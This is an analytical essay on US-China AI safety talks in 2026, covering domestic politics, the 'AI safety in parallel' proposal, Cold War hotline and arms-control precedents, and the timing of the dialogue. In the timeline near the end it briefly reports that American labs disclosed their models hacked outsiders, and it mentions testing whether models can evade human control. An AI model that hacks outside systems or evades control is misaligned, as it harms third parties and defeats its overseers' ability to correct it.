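Protectionism adds to the suspicion because it gives every security measure a possible commercial motive. Beijing has accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. Both complaints concern business as well as security, so neither side can easily satisfy the other with a safety measure.

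### Political permission at home

Domestic controls give leaders some political cover for safety talks. A president who already holds back American models for domestic reasons gives up little by discussing the policy with Beijing, and can tell critics that it would exist even if China did nothing.

But both governments have used their rivalry to justify supporting AI companies. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". Trump told reporters the same month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Voters who have often heard this may wonder why their government is now helping the other side make its models safer.

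After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. But in the same interview he called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

Other disputes also make cooperation harder. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists some that came before the May meeting. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

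Xi does not have to win an election, but Chinese officials and state media react sharply to anything that resembles containment. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, cooperation with China and continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". If American companies ask for Chinese help and a lasting American lead in the same document, Beijing will probably respond to the request for a lasting lead.

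Samm Sacks, a researcher, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was unnecessary. Sacks said Trump and Xi could "create political space" simply by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Lower-level officials could then meet without seeming disloyal. Xi has made such statements fairly consistently, but Trump has alternated between supporting guardrails and dismissing regulation, which leaves American officials less sure how far they may go.

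### What different people want from the talks

The most developed proposal that does not depend on a treaty is "AI safety in parallel", which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment sets out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would reduce the risks from its own models for its own security, regardless of what the other did. Officials would meet to share warnings about new threats and ways of testing for them, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Binding agreements would be welcome but not required.

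Some safety methods also make models more capable, and an official might reasonably refuse to share those with a rival. Sheehan suggests weighing the two effects. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

Sheehan's approach requires little verification. In a detailed conversation with a Chinese official, Americans could often tell whether the official's colleagues had thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards, even though they could not simply believe a claim that Beijing took the risk "very seriously". This would give them confidence in China's understanding of the problem, though not in its intentions. Without such information, leaders on each side are likely to assume that the other is racing ahead recklessly.

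The United States and China would not need to become more alike. Sheehan thinks Washington could learn from China's registration system and technical standards without adopting its controls on speech and private companies.

The main weakness is that separate national efforts may not do enough. If one country delays a dangerous model for three months, people in both countries are safer, but only the country that waits loses sales and time. A government that considers only its own interests will therefore delay less than is best for the two countries together. Binding agreements are meant to solve this problem. Sheehan concedes that parallel efforts may not be enough as the technology advances.

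The Center for American Progress wanted the governments to start discussing how to "pace the frontier", or moderate the speed of AI development. It wanted five results from the September talks, and the governments partly delivered two: an emergency channel, which they agreed to set up, and a date for further discussions. They did not define a genuine security threat, promise to publish their research on controlling AI, or issue a joint statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control.

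Others put more weight on regular contact than on any particular result. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Officials who already know each other should find it easier to reach the right person and understand a warning. A 2024 Lawfare article describes a case where this could matter. An American autonomous system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended.

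Meetings can also replace decisions. Jeffrey Prescott complained in a Carnegie commentary that Trump had thrown Xi a party instead of addressing AI safety.

Some Americans support the talks because the United States might learn about Chinese AI from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu called dialogue a form of "self-preservation" because it shows Washington where Chinese AI is going. Without it, Chu argued, the United States would not have the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

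This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to send officials who will say as little as possible. State involvement makes the problem worse, because an official who tests a company's unreleased models knows things that a foreign government would like to learn.

Bessent has described the talks as a product of American strength. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May Bessent doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading. He expected to write American practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". China has sought leverage too, pressing in Geneva for looser export controls. Singer and Sheehan both reject trading chips for safety. Sheehan argues that safety work needs sustained effort, and that a government doing it only as a concession would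 do it half-heartedly.

People who expect little from the talks point out that the main obstacles are old. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman named competition between the two AI industries, disagreement over the role of the United Nations, and different values. All three remained at the end of 2026, but Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The results so far fit the modest proposals best. The governments have agreed to exchange views and warnings, but each government and its companies still set their own pace of development.

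### What happened in the Cold War

The Cold War tests whether rivals must become alike before they can manage a dangerous technology together. In 1961 Jan Tinbergen thought experience was already changing both economic systems. Communist countries had accepted professional managers and unequal wages, while Western governments were taxing, spending and planning more. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped develop the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued in a 1968 essay that the two systems needed to converge for humanity to escape nuclear war. Brzezinski and Huntington had already rejected convergence in 1964.

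The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on safety measures without first converging. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the original hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. During the Six-Day War in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to explain that American warplanes were flying to help a damaged US ship, so that Soviet leaders would not think they were joining the fighting.

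US-Soviet arms control survived even a sharp move away from convergence. In August 1968, weeks after Sakharov's essay reached the West, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and crushed its reform movement. The invasion delayed arms talks by more than a year, but in 1972 the two governments signed limits on long-range missiles and missile defences, which each side could check with its own satellites.

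The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is one important piece of evidence in Sakharov's favour. It let each country's inspectors visit sites in the other, and Moscow accepted it after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to open up the Soviet system. That openness probably mattered more than any change in the Soviet economy, but it does suggest that political change can make the most intrusive checks easier to accept.

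Nuclear negotiators also had the advantage that their governments owned the missiles, so neither leader had to make a private company give anything up. In AI, governments first need some authority over the labs, and release controls provide part of it. They could get that authority from an ordinary licensing law. Government stakes in labs and barriers to foreign chips, the parts of the state-market model that cause the most suspicion, contribute much less to it. The United States and China could therefore supervise frontier models in more similar ways and still keep very different economies.

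The original hotline would need some changes for AI. The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a defence telephone link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds gaps in their speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. For example, a general who answered the defence line might not know how to respond to a warning about stolen model weights.

The United States and the Soviet Union traded relatively little with each other, while American and Chinese companies depend on each other for chips and minerals. Each government can therefore punish the other economically when it feels threatened. Kot argues that growing suspicion would have damaged the relationship less if the two countries had been less interdependent.

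### Why did the talks begin in 2026?

If convergence caused the talks, the relevant changes should have come first. The sequence of events gives little support to that idea.

| Date | Event | Bearing on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce but open no AI talks | Better trade relations were not enough |
| April 2026 | Mythos alarms officials in both countries | Fits a shared scare |
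| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to an AI dialogue at a summit dominated by trade | Fits both a scare and trade interests |
| June 2026 | Washington begins to control releases | Too late to explain the May agreement |
| July 2026 | American labs disclose that their models hacked outsiders | Fits a shared scare |
| September 2026 | Economic officials hold the first session | Fits trade interests |

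American officials were already drafting the June order when Trump went to Beijing, so plans for release controls may have had some influence. Earlier changes, such as the Intel stake, had no obvious connection to AI safety. Bessent also treated the two systems as distinct, saying in his November speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that their approaches would "not always converge", The Straits Times reported.

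Shared fear of AI's dangers explains the subject of the talks much better than similarity does. Lawder reports that in May the US Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix weaknesses that AI could expose. Bessent wanted the two governments to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. By September, more people were worried about losing control of AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

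Washington moved slowly, and fear does not explain why. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the discussion of AI at the May summit "surprisingly muted". China announced the new dialogue after the summit, but when CSIS published its analysis, the United States had issued no similar statement and the first session was still four months away.

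The leaders' interest in trade helps explain that timing. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* treats the May summit as part of six months of de-escalation, during which the US eased some chip controls and China suspended restrictions on rare earths. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that the September session prepared possible agreements on trade and AI for the coming summit.

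A dialogue was also an easy achievement for two leaders who wanted their meetings to look productive. After the May summit, Liu (2026) wrote in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington was "advertising deals" while Beijing was "advertising a doctrine". Washington could present a promise to talk about AI as a deal, and Beijing could present it as part of its doctrine.

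Fear of AI most likely made it a subject for talks, and trade diplomacy gave the governments an occasion to hold them. The Geneva talks came about in a similar way. Public alarm about AI grew from early 2023, but the governments agreed to discuss it only when Biden and Xi met that November to repair relations after the balloon incident. These are only two cases, and other causes may have contributed to both. But if the pattern holds, a collapse of the trade truce threatens the dialogue more than any difference between the two countries' economic systems.
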